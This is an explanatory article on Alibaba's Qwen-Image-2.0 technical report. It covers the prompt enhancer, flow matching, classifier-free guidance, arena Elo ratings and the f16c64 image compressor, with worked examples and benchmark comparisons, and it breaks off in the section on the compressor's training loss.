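# Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 technical report

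## The report, the model and the basics of image generation

Qwen-Image-2.0 is an AI model that generates images from written descriptions and edits existing images by following written instructions. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, best known for its language models, launched it on 10 February 2026. On 11 May 2026, the team published a technical report on how it built and trained the model. The report lists 33 core contributors and 42 others.

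Long text is first on the team's list of things that image models still do badly. A model may manage a shop sign and still fail at a full slide or a comic page. The team therefore built Qwen-Image-2.0 to accept prompts (the user's written requests) of up to about 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Writing systems with thousands of characters make the problem harder. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which covers the model's predecessor, points out that many Chinese characters rarely appear in ordinary images, so a model trained only on such images has too few examples of them to learn from. Mistakes in text are also easier to notice than a misplaced leaf, since one wrong stroke can turn a character into a different one or into a shape that isn't a character.

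The team also wants the model to produce photorealistic images at "2K" resolution (2048 by 2048 pixels) and to follow complicated instructions reliably. A demonstration prompt in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image API reference* combines most of these demands. It describes a winter street in Beijing with a calligraphy shop, a flower shop, a snowman holding a blackboard, a couple with a transparent balloon containing a toy capybara, and a delivery rider with "Smaller Model, Faster Speed" across his back. The model has to draw all of this and put about a dozen separate pieces of text on the right surfaces.

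The list also includes speed, because a model that makes many passes through a large network for every picture is expensive to run. It includes editing too, which the team wanted in the same model as generation. Editing adds the difficulty of preserving whatever the user did not mention, such as the face when someone asks for a different hair colour.

The central claim in the abstract is fairly modest. The team writes that human evaluators found Qwen-Image-2.0 substantially better than earlier Qwen-Image models at both generation and editing. Because the comparison is with earlier models in the same family, the family's history is worth knowing.

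### From Qwen-Image to Qwen-Image-2.0

Qwen released the first Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025, calling it a "20B MMDiT image foundation model". The 20B stands for 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. MMDiT is short for multimodal diffusion transformer, a network that turns noise into an image while processing text and image tokens together. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model (a language model that can also take in pictures) with 7 billion parameters, converted the prompt into a form the transformer could use. A third network compressed images eightfold in each direction. Training ended at a resolution of 1328 by 1328 pixels, so a 2K image has about 2.4 times as many pixels as the largest square images the first model trained on.

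The software developer Willison (2025) reported in *Qwen-Image* on launch day that the model had an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and that the download was 53.97 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is about 27 billion parameters, which is consistent with a 20-billion-parameter transformer stored with its 7-billion-parameter text encoder.

Over the following months the team developed generation and editing as separate models. The last versions before the merger were Qwen-Image-2512 for generation and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 for editing, both of which serve as comparisons in the May report. Qwen-Image-2.0 replaced both lines. According to The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy...*, the new model had 7 billion parameters at its February launch, roughly a third of its predecessor's size, and the team credited the reduction to months of work on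 merging the two lines. People could try it in a free demo on the Qwen Chat website or, by invitation, through Alibaba's cloud service. Until May, outsiders knew that the model was smaller and sharper but had little information about why, because the team had not yet explained the architecture.

The name "Qwen-Image-2.0" covers several sets of weights (the learned values of the parameters). In the May report, the team distinguishes a Base model, an RL model tuned further on human preferences, and a Distillation model that needs far fewer steps. Alibaba Cloud sells a "pro" series and an "accelerated" series, with dated versions from March, April and June 2026. A result for one version may not hold for another. Alibaba has since released Qwen-Image-2.1, which TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) covered in September.

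### The path of a request

A user's request goes first to the prompt enhancer, a language model that rewrites short requests as detailed descriptions. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, a one-line request for a realistic picture of a sitting orange cat with a joyful expression becomes a long paragraph that adds sunlight through a window, wooden floorboards, a modern living room, potted plants and a lush garden outside. Alibaba's service rewrites prompts by default, but users who want tighter control can switch the rewriting off.

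The expanded description then goes to the condition encoder, Qwen3-VL, which is the successor to the vision-language model in the first Qwen-Image. It converts each token of the text into a long list of numbers, usually called features, that represent what the token means in its context. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression...* points out that Qwen3-VL stays frozen, meaning the team trained the image transformer without changing Qwen3-VL's weights.

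The transformer comes next. It works on a latent, a grid of numbers that represents an image and is much smaller than the grid of pixels. The compressor divides width and height by 16, so the latent for a 2048 by 2048 image has 128 by 128 positions, with 64 numbers at each. At the start, the grid holds only random noise. The transformer takes the noisy grid and the text features as input and computes the direction in which each number should move. The sampling program moves all the numbers a little in those directions and passes the result back to the transformer. After enough rounds, the noise has become the latent of a cat.

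A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. It is half of the compressor, a variational autoencoder (VAE). The other half, the encoder, turns pixels into latents. Training and editing require the encoder, but generating an image from text alone does not. When a user supplies a picture to edit, the encoder compresses it into a latent, which the transformer receives along with the text features. The transformer can then copy details from the original that a written description would lose.

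This division of labour matters for judging the system because an error can enter at any stage. A misspelled poster may come from a rewrite that changed the user's wording, a transformer that drew the wrong strokes, or a decoder too coarse for small letters. Two images attributed to the same model may also differ just because only one user left the prompt enhancer on.

### Flow matching

The transformer learns its job by a method called flow matching. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, a companion report that the team published in June, give the equations. Call the latent of a real image $x_0$, and let $\epsilon$ be a grid of random noise of the same shape. A number $t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much noise goes into the mixture:

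$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t = 0$ the mixture is the clean latent, and at $t = 1$ it is pure noise. As $t$ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity along that line never changes:

$$v = \frac{dx_t}{dt} = \epsilon - x_0$$

In training, the network receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the condition $c$ (the features of the prompt, plus any input image). It has to predict $v$. The training program measures the squared difference between the prediction and the true velocity, and adjusts the weights to make that difference smaller on average:

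$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\rVert^2$$

To generate an image, the sampling program starts from fresh noise at $t = 1$ and follows the predicted velocity backwards to $t = 0$. To move back by $\Delta$, it subtracts $\Delta$ times the velocity from the current latent.

In an example with a single number, the clean value is 2 and the noise is −1, so the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. Halfway along, at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. One full step from the noise back to $t = 0$ gives −1 − 1 × (−3) = 2, which is the clean value. The number of steps doesn't affect the result when the true velocity is known, so four steps of a quarter each pass through −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 and also arrive at 2.

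The earlier *Qwen-Image Technical Report* puts the noise at $t = 0$ and the image at $t = 1$, so velocity is the image minus the noise. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report reverses the sign, but the method is the same.

### Why one step is not enough

During training, the program has the clean image it mixed with the noise, but during generation no clean image exists yet. Many different cats fit the same prompt, and pure noise doesn't indicate which one to draw. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of all the images that are still possible, because this minimizes the expected error, but averaging many sharp images produces a blurry one.

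To see this in the one-number example, suppose the training data contain two clean values, 2 and −2, equally often. Generation starts again from a noise value of −1. At $t = 1$ the noise carries no information about the clean value, so the best guess is the average, 0, and the best velocity is −1 − 0 = −1. One full step back gives −1 + 1 = 0, a value that never occurs in the data.

If the program takes two steps, the first moves the value to −0.5 at $t = 0.5$. At that point −2 is much more likely than 2 to be the destination, and a perfectly trained network would predict a velocity of about 2.86. The second step then ends at −1.93. Four steps end at −2.00 to two decimal places. The velocity changes as the possible destinations narrow, so the path curves, and a program that moves in straight lines needs short steps to follow it closely.

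A real latent at 2K holds about a million numbers that must be consistent with one another, and the possibilities narrow step by step. Xu and colleagues observe that the noisiest steps determine the picture's overall structure and layout, leaving finer detail to the later ones. They used 40 steps to generate the images for reinforcement learning, and the multi-step model in the May report also uses 40.

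Each step requires at least one complete pass through the transformer. Researchers call the number of passes the number of function evaluations (NFE), and for a given network and image size it largely determines how much time and compute an image takes. The prompt enhancer, condition encoder and decoder run outside this loop, so their share of the total grows as the number of steps falls.

### Classifier-free guidance

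The number of steps does not always equal the number of passes. Most image generators use a technique called classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. Plain predictions tend to follow the prompt too loosely. With CFG, the program therefore runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two results:

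$$v_{\text{guided}} = v_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(v_{\text{cond}} - v_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $v_{\text{cond}}$ is the velocity with the prompt, $v_{\text{uncond}}$ is the velocity without it, and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. If the network predicts −3 for some number in the latent with the prompt and −2 without it, the prompt lowers the velocity by 1. A scale of 4 multiplies that difference by four, giving −2 + 4 × (−1) = −6. Very high scales tend to produce garish colours and images that all look alike, so users have to find a middle setting.

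This works only if the network can make sensible predictions without a prompt. The Qwen team trained it to do so by randomly withholding the condition in 10 per cent of cases throughout training. Many image services use the same mechanism to offer a "negative prompt", a list of things the user does not want to see. Common open-source software uses the negative prompt in the second pass, instead of no prompt, and the formula then pushes the image away from it.

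Guidance doubles the computation. Forty guided steps need 40 passes with the prompt and 40 without, for a total of 80 NFE. Some programs run each pair of passes at the same time on the same chip, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

CFG is nearly indispensable for the base version of Qwen-Image-2.0. When Xu and colleagues left it out of reinforcement learning, the model gradually lost the ability to reproduce artistic styles and the likenesses of famous people. They attribute this to the base model's reliance on CFG to express what it had learned. In the last stage of training, they taught a student model to reproduce its teachers' guided predictions directly, so the student needs only one pass per step.

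The best-known number in the May report is the reduction from 40 steps to 4 passes through the network (NFE), but the size of the reduction depends on how many passes each of the 40 steps took. If each took two, the network runs a twentieth as often as before. If the guidance was already built in, each took one, and the network runs a tenth as often.

### Elo ratings

None of this arithmetic measures whether the pictures are any good, and no formula does so to everyone's satisfaction. Developers lean heavily on votes instead. On an "arena" website, a visitor enters a prompt, receives images from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The operator turns many thousands of such votes into an Elo rating for each model, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of votes for A is

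$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings are each predicted to win 50 per cent of the votes between them. A lead of 20 points raises the higher-rated model's share to 53 per cent, 100 points to 64 per cent, and 400 points to 91 per cent, or ten wins for every loss. The operator chooses the ratings that make these predicted shares match the recorded votes as closely as possible.

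The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. A figure such as the 1168 that the team quotes for Qwen-Image-2.0 is therefore meaningful only alongside the scores of other models on the same site, and ratings from different arenas cannot be compared. The 1168 comes from LMArena, which a separate organisation runs, while at the February launch Alibaba used its own arena, AI Arena. A narrow preference also counts exactly as much as an overwhelming one. A lead of 100 points means that people chose one model's images nearly twice as often as the other's, which can happen even when the two images in each pair were hard to tell apart.

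## The module that expands short prompts

Someone who types "a poster for our flower show" has not chosen a typeface, a place for the date or a background, so the image transformer has to settle all of this while it removes noise. A vague prompt can work for a picture of a cat and a sofa, since almost any arrangement will do. It usually doesn't work for a poster or an infographic, because the parts have to line up and guide the reader in a sensible order. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, argue that the quality of such images depends both on how well the model draws and on how fully the prompt specifies layout, visual hierarchy and the relations between objects, which few users describe in that much detail.

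The team addresses this with a prompt enhancer, which started as Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion parameters. The enhancer is larger than the image model Qwen announced in February, which has 7 billion parameters.

### Training data made by deletion

To learn rewriting, a model needs pairs of short and detailed prompts. *PromptEnhancer* (2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes collecting short prompts and having a stronger language model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro or DeepSeek-V3, expand each one. The Qwen team instead started with detailed image captions and removed information until they read like prompts a user would type.

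First, a language model sorts each caption into one of four classes: General, Portrait, Text or Complex Text. The class determines which deletions make sense. The program then picks a few deletion strategies at random, with preset probabilities. Some simplify the style or make the wording colloquial, while others remove descriptions of the lighting, texture, layout or background, or make them vaguer. The team can change the probabilities to produce prompts that are slightly incomplete or very vague.

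The pipeline reverses each deletion into an instruction for restoring what was removed. It records these instructions as a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Each training example therefore consists of a short prompt, the reasoning and the full prompt.

The following example is invented. Suppose that the detailed caption, which belongs to the Text class, reads:

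> A vertical poster on cream paper has "Spring Flower Show" across the top in dark green capitals. A watercolour of red tulips in a white jug, lit softly from the left, fills the middle. "Saturday, 2 pm, Village Hall" is in small type at the bottom.

| Deletion | Details removed | Reversed, as a step of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | vertical format, title at the top, picture in the middle, small type at the bottom | People read the title first, so it goes at the top, with the practical details below the picture. |
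| Lighting and background | soft light from the left, cream paper | Tulips suit soft daylight, and pale paper keeps the text legible. |
| Style | watercolour, dark green capitals, white jug | A village event suits a handmade look, with lettering the colour of leaves. |

The final step makes the wording colloquial, which gives "can you do a poster for our spring flower show, saturday 2pm village hall, with red tulips". The rewriter has to produce the reasoning and then the full caption from this line.

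The method is attractive in practice because the full prompt describes a picture that exists, so its details are known to fit together. The prompt also resembles the captions that the image model learned from. *Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the Qwen team's October follow-up, measured this resemblance for the newer Qwen-Image-2.1. The team trained rewriters on captions and compared the word frequencies in their output with those in real training captions. The difference was 0.111 for the team's 9-billion-parameter rewriter and 0.229 for Qwen-3.8-Max, a large general model that they only instructed to expand prompts.

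A weakness of this method is that the short prompt does not contain the details the model is trained to add. Nothing in "red tulips" implies a white jug. The reasoning looks like a deduction from the prompt, but the pipeline generated it with access to the full caption. A model trained on many such triplets can learn which details usually accompany which requests. It also learns to add them as if the prompt implied them, whether or not the user had something else in mind.

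Inventing details would do more damage in editing. The user's picture already determines the light, the background and the face, and a rewriter that invents new ones may change what the user wanted to keep. The team therefore did not use random deletion for editing. Instead, a multimodal language model, which reads both text and images, summarised long annotations into concise editing instructions. The team trained the same 9-billion-parameter rewriter on both kinds of data.

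### From imitation to reward

Training began with supervised learning on the prepared examples, which adjusted the model's weights to make each next token of the recorded answer more probable. This teaches the form of a good rewrite, but it only compares the model's wording with the recorded wording. Two quite different descriptions of a flower-show poster might both produce good posters, and supervised learning would still penalise the one that differs from the recorded caption.

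The team then switched to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek's researchers developed for mathematical reasoning. The rewriter produces several versions of the same request, a frozen image generator draws a picture from each, and the training program scores the results. GRPO turns the scores into advantages, which indicate how much better or worse each version did than the others in its group. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *APE*, an NVIDIA study that trained small rewriters in a similar way, give the formula. For $G$ versions with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

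$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2 + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four versions earn rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3, and the squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so $\sigma$ is about 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the wording of the last version more probable and that of the first less probable. The two middle versions give no push in either direction. (Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which would give ±1.22.)

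Rewards of 12, 13, 13 and 14 would produce the same advantages, so an easy request on which every picture scores well counts no more than a hard one. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a version's probability, and it usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The team later used an adapted form of GRPO on the image model itself.

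The reward for the prompt enhancer has three parts. Multimodal language models evaluate the pictures for visual consistency and aesthetic quality, and fixed rules check the text of the rewrite. Zhao and colleagues do not list the rules or give the weight of each part. The weights matter because a strong aesthetic reward would favour attractive additions that the user didn't request, and only the other two parts could counter this.

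The generator is frozen during this stage, so any improvement has to come from the wording. *PromptRL* (2026) describes training the rewriter and the image generator together so that they adapt to each other. This may produce better pictures, but it makes it harder to tell which of the two improved.

### Four pictures, and later measurements

The team writes that the module "consistently improves generation quality, prompt following, and reasoning performance". Its evidence is a figure that compares images from four original prompts with images from the rewritten versions. The prompts ask for a glacial waterfall and a castle above the clouds; the Mona Lisa as a geisha in the style of ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints), with her smile and pose unchanged; an ink painting with the complete text of the poem *Yellow Crane Tower*; and a 4-by-4 sudoku grid with three empty cells.

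The poem and the sudoku illustrate well what a language model can contribute. The user gives only the poem's title, so the system has to supply its 56 characters, and the sudoku needs 13 numbers that fit the rules. A rewriter can work out both in words, so the image model only has to draw them. But four examples chosen by the developers are not enough to support the word "consistently", and the figure includes no scores, votes or failure rates.

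Zhang and colleagues reported measurements in October, using a revised training method and Qwen-Image-2.1 as the generator. They used *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), the Qwen team's own test of 1,000 prompts. A judge model marks each picture on up to 56 aspects as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or excellent (100), and the scores are averages of these marks. Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 54.36 with users' original requests, 60.28 with a 9-billion-parameter rewriter and 62.17 with an internal 397-billion-parameter rewriter. Expert annotators also compared pictures for 500 requests, and they preferred pictures made with the large rewriter to those made from the original requests by a margin of 35 percentage points.

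The gain is large, but most of it doesn't depend on the special training. Qwen-3.8-Max, with instructions but no training for the task, reached 59.59, and GPT-5.5 reached 60.10. Training brought a much smaller and cheaper model up to that level. The team also measured the effect of each training stage on the 397-billion-parameter rewriter. Supervised learning on ordinary expansions of short prompts added 5.50 points to the score for original requests. Switching the targets to captions of well-designed images added another 1.66, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.65.

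Even that last gain appeared only when the judge, a multimodal model, scored all the pictures for a request side by side. When it scored each picture separately, reinforcement learning lowered the benchmark score slightly, from 61.52 to 61.36. On pairs of pictures that people had also compared, the separate scores agreed with the human choice 50.9 per cent of the time, close to chance, and the side-by-side scores agreed 59.1 per cent of the time. The May report does not specify which kind of scoring its judges used, so the benefit of its reinforcement learning stage is uncertain.

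In the NVIDIA study, Huang, Wu and colleagues tested rewriters with the older Qwen-Image-2512 on UniGenBench, a benchmark with short and long versions of its prompts. In their trained system, one step identifies what needs more detail, other steps write that detail, and another assembles the final prompt.

| Rewriter used with Qwen-Image-2512 | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.749 | 0.887 |
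| Qwen3-4B, untrained, in one step | 0.706 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, in several steps | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, in several steps | 0.867 | 0.876 |

A good rewriter improved results for short prompts a great deal. It barely changed them for prompts that were already long, and Gemini's rewrites made those results slightly worse. The untrained small model made results worse for both, especially for long prompts. Reinforcement learning again helped modestly. In a separate test with another image generator, Z-Image-turbo, supervised learning raised the 4-billion-parameter system's short-prompt score from 0.772 to 0.823, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.836.

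A rewriter can also make results worse by adding too little detail. Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of their 9-billion-parameter model on increasingly detailed captions. The two versions trained on the least detailed captions scored 44.65 and 51.36, below the 54.36 for requests that weren't rewritten, while the two trained on the most detailed scored 55.39 and 57.31. This supports the Qwen team's preference for long, specific rewrites, at least on its own benchmark.

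### When the added detail is wrong

A benchmark score can rise while an individual user gets the wrong picture. Runware, which sells access to image models, gives an example in its documentation for the later Qwen-Image-3.0. Given the prompt "a fishing harbour at dawn", the rewriter added a lighthouse, a moored fleet and a name for a boat. Runware says users get the detail without having to write it, but they "stop choosing what the detail is".

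This helps a user who has no particular harbour in mind, but it works less well when the rewriter contradicts something the user did decide. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that improves prompts over several rounds, warns that a language model may treat a deliberately fantastical request as a mistake and "fix" it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) more broadly criticises rewriters that expand every prompt, including those that needed no change. Its own rewriter first works out what the user wants, then adds only what the request requires.

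In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured one form of the problem. They wrote prompts that mention an object without asking for it to appear, such as a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". They used an AI judge, checked against human labels, to count how often the object appeared anyway. One of the two rewriters they tested was the official one for the first Qwen-Image, which predates the module in Qwen-Image-2.0.

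When a prompt excluded an object, as in "no horse", the first Qwen-Image still drew the object in 64 per cent of pictures. With its own rewriter, the figure rose to 81 per cent, apparently because the rewriter kept the word and stated explicitly that the object was absent. In the three image generators that the researchers examined, the word for an unwanted object received 83 to 90 per cent as much attention (the weight a transformer gives each token) as it did in prompts that asked for the object. Only leaving the word out worked well, and a rewriter from the company Ideogram did this much more often than Qwen's did.

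The Qwen rewriter also made results worse when the object should have been hidden, for instance inside a closed jar. It raised the failure rate of all five generators to between 84 and 91 per cent. But both rewriters usually helped when the prompt negated the object, a character only imagined it, or it appeared only in a comparison ("as fierce as a tiger"). Across these three cases, they lowered the failure rate in 29 of the 30 combinations of rewriter, generator and case. The exception was the Qwen rewriter with Qwen's own generator on negated objects.

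These figures do not apply directly to Qwen-Image-2.0, whose rewriter is newer and was trained differently. There is still some reason to expect trouble, because captions of finished pictures seldom mention what is absent, so the deletion pipeline probably produces few requests of the "no horse" kind. Using multimodal models as judges may help. Huang, Kim and colleagues found that several standard automatic scores tend to favour pictures that show the unwanted object, whereas a multimodal judge preferred pictures without it in three of the four types of prompt. Users of Alibaba's service can also put "horse" in the negative prompt and leave it out of the main request, since Alibaba Cloud states that rewriting does not change the negative prompt.

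Another group at Alibaba tried to limit the damage by rewriting less often. In *Wan-Image*, published two weeks before the Qwen report, Mao, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt enhancer that also classifies requests. When a user asks for a new picture from text alone, it rewrites only certain kinds of request, such as posters, infographics, interface designs, storyboards, technical diagrams and problems that require reasoning. The Wan team explains that its image model already handles many ordinary requests well. The Qwen team describes no such filter, and its General and Portrait classes suggest that it meant the module for ordinary pictures too.

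The Wan team also built its rewriter in two sizes. A 2-billion-parameter version writes 400 to 600 tokens without visible reasoning and takes about a second. A 30-billion-parameter version reasons first and produces 1,500 to 2,000 tokens in all. The delay matters more when the image model needs only four steps. For editing, the Wan rewriter fills in two fields, one for what should stay the same and one for what should change. The first field spells out the user's unstated wish to leave everything else unchanged, which the Qwen team's concise instructions may not do.

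Both teams train the module with supervised learning and then GRPO. The Wan team rewards fidelity to the user's intent, rich description and correct language. Its evidence for the module also consists of selected pictures, so the two reports don't show whether it is better to rewrite every prompt or only some. The NVIDIA results favour leaving long prompts alone. For short prompts, Zhang and colleagues found gains broad enough to make rewriting a reasonable default.

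### Scores for the rewriter and the generator together

Prompt rewriting also makes image models harder to compare. In the leaderboard reproduced by The Decoder, the arena rating of 1168 that the Qwen team quotes belongs to qwen-image-2.0-pro-2026-04-22. Alibaba Cloud lists prompt rewriting among this version's features, and its service has rewriting on by default. Arena visitors may therefore have voted on the combined work of the prompt enhancer and the image model. The team does not mention the enhancer when it reports the rating.

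This hardly matters to a customer, who buys the combination. Many competitors also rewrite prompts internally, so switching the module off for Qwen alone would be unfair. But with the module on, the rating is weak evidence of how good the new compressor or transformer is.

Rewriting prompts can change a model's rank on Qwen-Image-Bench considerably. In the original ranking of 18 models, Qwen-Image-2.1 would have come eleventh with the original requests and second with the 9-billion-parameter rewriter. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro came fifth with 57.84, which is 3.48 points above Qwen-Image-2.1 with the original requests, even though 2.1 is newer. Rewriting in the Pro version's test would explain this gap, but the Pro version may also be a stronger generator.

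The comparison with earlier Qwen models has the same problem. Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro scored 5.78 points more than Qwen-Image-2512, and the 9-billion-parameter rewriter alone added 5.92 points to Qwen-Image-2.1. Better-worded prompts could in principle produce a gain that large without any change to the image model. Anyone with access to Alibaba's service could measure how much the rewriter contributes by running the same prompts through Qwen-Image-2.0 with rewriting on and off.

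## The image compressor

The compressor limits how sharp a finished picture can be. If it smears small letters, the letters on a poster will be smeared however well the transformer generates them. The compressor also determines the size and shape of the latent, which affects how much computation the transformer needs.

The Qwen team describes a three-way trade-off between the compression ratio, the accuracy of the rebuilt image and "diffusability", or how easily a diffusion model learns to generate the latents. A smaller latent leaves out detail, while a larger one keeps detail that the transformer must then learn to predict, including fine texture with no obvious pattern. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the rival FLUX image models, describes the same trade-off but calls the last property "learnability".

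### The same amount of data in fewer positions

A colour picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels consists of 12,582,912 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first Qwen-Image used a common type of compressor called f8c16, which divides width and height by 8 and stores 16 numbers, or channels, at each position. Its latent for this picture has 256 × 256 × 16 = 1,048,576 numbers. The f16c64 compressor in Qwen-Image-2.0 divides width and height by 16 and stores 64 channels, so its latent has 128 × 128 × 64 = 1,048,576 numbers. Both latents therefore contain a twelfth as many numbers as the original picture.

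The Decoder's headline about doubled compression is therefore right for each side of the image but wrong for the amount of data. The team is open about this, and writes that f16c64 keeps "the same total channel bottleneck" as f8c16. Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, a companion report on the team's compressors, explain the choice. They start from the principle that accuracy depends mostly on the total,

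$$N = \frac{C\,H\,W}{f^2}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, $f$ is the number that divides them and $C$ is the number of channels. Doubling $f$ cuts the total to a quarter, and quadrupling $C$ restores it.

The number of positions does fall, from 65,536 to 16,384. This matters because the transformer's computation depends on how many tokens it processes. The amount of numbers in each token hardly affects it, since the first layer converts every token to a list of fixed length. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, and a quarter of the tokens would need only a sixteenth as much.

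### How many tokens the transformer reads

That calculation assumes one token per position, but the first Qwen-Image's transformer combined each two-by-two square of latent positions into one token (a "patch size" of 2). Each token had 64 input numbers, 16 for each of the four positions, according to *QwenImageTransformer2DModel*, Hugging Face's documentation for the transformer.

| Latent | Positions per token | Tokens for a 2048 × 2048 image | Numbers per token |
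|---|---|---|---|
| f8c16, as in the first Qwen-Image | 2 × 2 | 16,384 | 64 |
| f16c64, read singly | 1 | 16,384 | 64 |
| f16c64, still grouped | 2 × 2 | 4,096 | 256 |

If the new transformer uses each position as a separate token, it processes as many tokens as the old one, with as many numbers in each, so the compressor doesn't reduce its work. If it still groups positions into tokens, it processes a quarter as many tokens.

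In a transformer with the old model's proportions, attention accounts for a little under half of the computation at 16,384 image tokens. Reducing the count to 4,096 would divide the attention computation by 16 and the rest by 4, leaving about a sixth of the total. The reduction matters more for editing, because the uploaded picture adds its own tokens. A 2K edit of a 2K picture would involve 32,768 image tokens without the reduction and 8,192 with it.

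The Qwen team does not state the patch size of Qwen-Image-2.0. It says it chose 16-fold compression "to further accelerate" the transformer's training, which suggests that the model groups latent positions, since reading them singly would give it as many tokens as its predecessor. But other models with high compression do read single positions. Tencent's HunyuanImage-2.1, which divides each side by 32, has a patch size of 1 according to Hugging Face's *HunyuanImageTransformer2DModel*. The Qwen team also used single positions for f16 latents in its own small-scale experiments, while grouping f8 latents two by two. Both kinds therefore had 256 tokens for a 256 by 256 image, which made the comparison fair but removed the reduction in tokens.

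The later model, Qwen-Image-2.1, offers a clue. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide to running that model on ordinary computers, tells users to choose image sides divisible by 32. Qwen's own preset sizes follow this rule. One of them is 2400 by 1792 pixels, and 2,400 is not divisible by 64, so the basic unit is probably no larger than 32 pixels. A 16-fold compressor with two-by-two grouping would produce a 32-pixel unit, whereas without grouping the sides would only need to be multiples of 16. A 32-fold compressor without grouping would also produce a 32-pixel unit, and the Qwen team has built such compressors. Either design would give Qwen-Image-2.1 4,096 tokens at 2K.

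The rule could also exist just for convenience in the software, and a later model may differ from Qwen-Image-2.0. It is more likely that Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a quarter of the old token count, but this is a guess.

### Shortcuts around the layers

An f16 encoder compresses each block of 16 by 16 pixels from 768 numbers to 64. It does this with convolutional layers, which pass small filters over the image and shrink it step by step. Sharp edges tend to get lost in the process, which is a problem for text because letters consist mostly of sharp edges.

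The team's remedy is a shortcut that carries pixel information past these layers. It stacks the values of each block of neighbouring pixels as channels at a single position, which reduces width and height without any filtering. The result then joins the output of the layers deeper in the network. The shortcut has no weights to train. Because the layers no longer have to pass on all the information themselves, they mainly have to correct what the shortcut provides.

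The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* compares three versions of an f16c64 compressor, all trained from scratch. One had no shortcuts, one had local shortcuts, and one had a global shortcut from the pixels to the deep layers. The training curves show that the global version learned fastest, and the team adopted it for the whole series of compressors in that report. The curves are weaker evidence of how much the versions would differ after very long training. The main Qwen-Image-2.0 report mentions parameter-free shortcuts but does not specify whether they are local or global.

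The compressor's encoder has 79 million parameters and its decoder has 259 million, compared with 54 million and 73 million in the first Qwen-Image. Making the decoder much larger than the encoder makes sense because the encoder has to process the transformer's training images, while the decoder isn't used in that training. The decoder runs only once per generated image, so its extra size adds little computation.

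For the companion series, the team also left out attention layers, which some compressors include. Attention over a very large image needs a lot of memory, and the team saw no significant loss of quality without it.

### Training on documents and very small letters

The first Qwen-Image borrowed its encoder from Wan2.1, an Alibaba video model. The team froze this encoder and trained only a new image decoder, using PDFs, slides, posters and artificial paragraphs in English and Chinese. Although the frozen encoder never learned to store text well, the new decoder learned to recover much more from its output. On the team's internal text images, the new decoder raised the accuracy score from Wan2.1's 26.77 to 36.63, a very large gain on the scale explained below.

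For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team again trained the compressor on a large internal collection of documents and artificial paragraphs. The companion report describes how the team now prepares such data. The full collection contains billions of images. One filter removes blurred pictures, since a compressor can't learn sharp edges from them. Another uses optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, to find pictures with dense text. The team also adds screenshots of academic papers, slides, posters and web pages.

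It also has a program that draws text at sizes from 5 to 20 pixels per character. At 5 pixels, about ten characters fit into the 16 by 16 block that one latent position represents. The program places this text on backgrounds from ordinary photographs. Compressors trained only on black letters on white did poorly on real images, where text often appears on wood, fabric or sky.

The order of training also matters. The team starts with general images at low resolution and gradually raises the resolution to 2K. It phases in real documents and adds artificial text last. It balances text with other pictures throughout, because letters and natural textures make different demands on the network.

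### The training loss

The compressor learns by encoding an image, rebuilding it and adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures what went wrong. In the companion report, the loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{pixel}} + a\,L_{\text{perceptual}} + b\,L_{\text{semantic}}$$

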